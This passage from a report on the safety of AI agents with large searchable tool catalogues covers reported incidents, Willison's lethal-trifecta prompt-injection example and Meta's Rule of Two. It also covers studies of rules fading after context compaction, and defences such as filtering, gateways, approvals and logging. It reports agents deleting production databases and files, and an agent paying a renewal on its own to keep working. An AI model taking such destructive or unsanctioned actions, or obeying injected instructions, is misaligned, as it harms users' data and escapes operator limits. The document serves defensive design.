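An agent can also do harm by failing to find a tool. It is most likely to have to search for the rarely used but important tools that Microsoft describes. If the search misses the tool that replaces a leaked password, an intruder can keep using the password while the agent tries other queries. Recall at k gives that miss the same weight as a failure to find a weather tool.

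### Accidents without an attacker

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job for the startup PocketOS when it found a credential in the company's code and used it to delete the production database and its backups. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes the incident. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to step in.

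In November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), Baude got the files back only because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

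Cross also describes a September accident in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, but it misjudged where the copy ended because of a special kind of Windows folder link. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats this account as an allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another reported case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release.

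It is hard to say how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it has an interest in a high number. The count also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks went well.

An agent needs only one general tool, such as a terminal, to delete files, so these accidents are evidence about what an agent's access lets it affect rather than about the size of its catalogue. Stein attributes earlier accidents of this kind to agents having tools for irreversible actions. A large catalogue could let agents make similar mistakes with payments, customer records and messages that can't be unsent.

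### Tools that are dangerous together

Two tools that are each safe enough alone can be dangerous in the same agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has no access to private data has little to leak. If it has that access but can't send anything, a hidden instruction in an email can't get the data to the attacker.

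GitHub's MCP server once let an agent read public bug reports, open private code and publish pull requests. An attacker could post instructions in a bug report that led the agent to publish private code in a pull request. Willison argues that MCP makes such combinations likely because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

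- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates with the outside.

In Meta's example, an email assistant could follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders or by working in a test environment with no private data. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants human approval or another reliable check.

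A short list of tools may comply with this rule by luck, but a large catalogue almost never will. Suppose that 20 percent of tools read private data, 20 percent return text from strangers and 10 percent can send data out, independently of one another. The chance that a random set of tools covers all three is:

| Tools in the catalogue | Chance of all three capabilities |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 52% |
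| 50 | 99% |

Tool search makes the combination harder to notice. An agent might find a tool for reading email in one search, one for querying a customer database in the next and one for posting to a website in a third. It would then have all three capabilities in the same session, even though no single shortlist included them all.

The host could still prevent the combination by tracking what the session has done. Meta allows an agent that has browsed the web to open internal systems, as long as it first permanently loses the ability to communicate. With tool search, the host could remove all sending tools from the index before the agent opens those systems, and refuse any calls to them afterwards.

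Willison and Meta disagree about how much protection a check provides. Willison advises users to avoid the combination and considers a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks a failure, since an attacker can keep trying. Meta accepts an agent with all three properties if it is supervised, but warns that a user may approve a request without reading it.

Meta also says that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Baude's request probably complied with the rule, since it involved private files and the power to change them but apparently no text from strangers.

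### What an operator can check in advance

An operator who gives an agent 20 fixed tools can read all their definitions in about an hour, at 950 tokens per definition. Reading the definitions of 1,000 tools would take about 48 hours, and the operator still wouldn't know which of them would appear together in the model's context. A search that returns five of 1,000 tools can produce more than eight trillion different shortlists.

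The catalogue can also change after the review. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a tool that writes data. Someone might notice the new tool in a fixed list, but in a searchable catalogue it may not appear until a query matches it.

OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as one by one. Ten tools form 45 pairs, which a team could test by hand, but 1,000 tools form 499,500. A company with a large catalogue would have to group its tools by what they can do, such as reading customer data or sending messages, and test the groups, which would miss any tool placed in the wrong group.

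### Rules that fade in long sessions

Operators often restrict an agent with a written rule, such as "never email a contract to anyone outside the company". The model can stop following the rule if the host leaves it out when summarizing the conversation, or as other text accumulates in the context window.

#### When a summary drops the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction affects compliance with such rules in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each session included a rule, such as a $100 spending limit, followed by unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule. The models never broke a rule they could still see in full, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 percent of runs.

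The models varied widely around the average. After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, Gemini broke one in 4 percent of runs, Sonnet in 19 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 in 59 percent each. Much of the difference depended on which model wrote the summary. In a separate, smaller test that used only company rules, GLM broke them in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent from DeepSeek's.

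The kind of rule and its place in the conversation also mattered:

| Condition | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Company-specific rules | 50 points |
| General safety norms | 6 points |
| Company rule in the developer's system message | none |
| Company rule in a user's instruction | 50 points |
| Company rule in the agent's memory | 45 points |
| Company rule in a tool's output | 33 points |

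Models refuse some dangerous requests without a rule, such as one to disclose a customer's social security number, so losing the rule makes little difference for those requests. They do not enforce a company's spending limit unless a rule tells them to. The system message stayed intact in this test because the host did not compact it. Restoring the rule after each compaction also reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens.

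The summaries in this experiment were very short, which made losses more likely. In a separate test, violations rose from 7 to 28 percent as the length limit fell from 300 words to 15. Chen also told the agents to finish with a single tool call, which may have encouraged them to act instead of asking.

Tool search probably helps here. Tool definitions loaded at the start leave less room for the conversation, so the host has to summarize it sooner. Loading them only when needed delays the first summary, which is the first point at which a rule could be lost.

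#### When the rule is still there

A model can also fail to follow a rule that is still in its context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 mostly older models a debugging job and a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every answer, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. In half of the comparison, the host also loaded 20 definitions of unrelated cloud tools, which added about 10,000 tokens.

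The table shows how often a model broke at least one rule, first without and then with the added tools.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% → 63% | 83% → 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% → 23% | 47% → 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% → 22% | 27% → 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% → 20% | 3% → 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 3% |

Extra tool definitions made several models less likely to follow instructions early in a conversation. For most of them, the difference had disappeared by turn 25, when the conversation itself was long. Gemma was almost unaffected, so the problem isn't inevitable. Each figure comes from about 30 runs, so only the larger differences are informative.

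Compliance with prohibitions fell more than compliance with requirements. Without the added tools, Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 20 percent at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. One possible reason is that each answer with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, while an answer without bullet points doesn't remind it of the ban. An operator who checks only for the incident number could therefore miss a broken prohibition.

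Gamage tested a ban on bullet points but no rules like a ban on deleting records, and the first is a poor proxy for the second. Chen's results suggest that the difference matters, since general safety norms held up much better than arbitrary company rules.

A longer context can make a model refuse harmful requests more often or less often. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to such requests. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent, and GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to either 10 percent or about half the original rate, since the paper reports both figures. But at that length Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals didn't lead to more harm. All of these models are now old.

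A stronger model may not solve the problem. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) argues that any rule stated only in the prompt remains exposed to the text that the task produces. Its system stores an obstacle's position outside the model's context and checks the robot arm's route before the arm moves. A host can do the same for tools by enforcing a spending limit in the payment system, where the length of the conversation doesn't affect it.

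### How a large catalogue can be safer

Tool search can also reduce harm. A model that sees only five tools for reading invoices won't see `delete_customer` and pick it by mistake. The model can still call that tool, but it has to search for something like it first. This protection is weakest when the user's request resembles the destructive tool's description, as when someone asks to "clear" an old record.

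Models also seem fairly good at avoiding dangerous tools. In DynamicMCPBench, agents used a forbidden destructive tool in only 0.9 percent of the runs that offered one. The short tool lists in that test always included the right tools, so the rate could be higher when a search misses the safe alternative.

A single gateway can check every call. Microsoft says that `call_tool`, the calling tool in Foundry, can apply a company's policies before it passes a call on. Without a gateway, each of 50 servers may have its own permissions and log, and a team has to configure all 50 correctly. The security team can also use the gateway to disable a tool for every agent at once, though a faulty rule there affects every agent too.

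Many narrow tools may be safer than a few broad ones. Stein notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, while a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. A company can allow 300 narrow tools and block the 20 that delete things, but it is much harder to block every terminal command that does so. A catalogue of 1,000 well-labelled tools could therefore give an agent less power than a terminal and an administrator's password.

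### Limiting what the agent can find and call

The most direct safeguard is for the host to remove every tool that the user isn't allowed to use or that the task doesn't need. It can do this before it builds the search index. If it filtered the results after the search instead, forbidden tools would take up places on the shortlist, so a search that returned five tools, three of them forbidden, would leave the model with only two.

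Filtering tools by user is fairly easy, since companies already keep records of who may do what. But a finance manager may be allowed to pay any supplier, and an agent that only has to summarize invoices for the manager shouldn't have that permission. Filtering by task is stricter, but someone has to know in advance what the task will involve. If the filter is too narrow, the agent will fail or users will ask for a broader one.

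Removing a tool from the index doesn't prevent an agent from calling it. The model may remember the tool's name from earlier in the conversation, or a program it writes may call the tool directly, so the host has to check permissions again when the agent makes a call. OpenAI advises companies to put each check as close as possible to the system it protects and to issue short-lived credentials that work only for the current task. These measures also limit what an agent can do with a credential it happens to find, as the agent at PocketOS did.

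A permission check can approve a call that nobody wanted. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to pay for a renewal so that it can keep working. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the payment commits the company to a new contract. A check on the tool, supplier and amount would approve the payment. To stop it, the company would need a rule that new commitments fall outside the task.

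### Approving actions that nobody can undo

Human approval can catch such a payment, as long as the person has time to think about it. Suppose the agent from the earlier example makes 2,000 calls, a third of which change something and one of which is destructive. A person who had to approve every change would get about 670 requests, and would probably stop reading them long before the destructive one came. If only irreversible calls needed approval, and they made up 2 percent of the total, there would be 40 requests.

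The request also has to describe the effect of the action, as in "Send the attached contract to an address outside the company?" A request that reads only "Use Gmail?" is of little help. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination.

Requiring approval before an agent sends something doesn't protect data it has already read, which may leak through another permitted tool. Companies also have to decide which actions count as irreversible, and renumbering pages wouldn't have looked like one. Baude's files survived because there was a copy outside the agent's reach. Such copies are a good safeguard against deletions that nobody thought to prevent, but they can't undo an email or a payment.

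Coding agents are moving towards fewer interruptions. Willison noted in 2026 that Claude Code's auto mode, which asks the user for fewer approvals, had become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. But in a survey that Stein cites, 68 percent of organizations using agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

### Versions, logs and tests

A company can also freeze its catalogue and release changes as new versions. Microsoft recommends testing a new version of a Foundry toolbox before agents use it. OpenAI suggests blocking any newly exposed action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. This catches a read-only connector that gains a tool for writing data. Like pinning a definition, it doesn't catch changes to the code behind a tool, and it also delays useful fixes.

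When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the agent did and on whose authority. OpenAI's minimum list of what to log includes the person who started the task, the agent, each action and its destination, any approvals and the result. With tool search, the host should also record each query and the shortlist returned. If an agent used `send_bulk_email` to answer one customer, investigators could then check whether `send_email` was on the shortlist. If it was, the model chose badly, but if it was missing, its description or the search needs work.

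People can use logs to work out what went wrong after the harm is done, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI points out that responders have to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials to limit damage that is still under way. Another service may still hold a valid credential after the agent stops, and work already in progress may continue after the credentials are revoked. Detailed logs also contain private data, so they need protection.

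Tests are more informative when they use the catalogue the company will deploy, including its near-duplicate and destructive tools. In DynamicMCPBench, agents looked more capable with hand-picked lists than when a search chose their tools, and a safety test on a short list could be misleading in the same way. The destructive tools should run in a sandbox, so that the company can count attempts to use them without suffering the damage.

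Test results also go out of date. Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded calls to live servers, and only a third of the completed calls returned the same result as before. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different, so a test based on old recordings may no longer reflect what the agent will encounter.

Even a realistic test will miss rare events unless it is very large. If a destructive mistake occurs once in 2,000 calls, a company would need to run about 6,000 calls to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It would also have to repeat the test after every significant change to the catalogue or the model.
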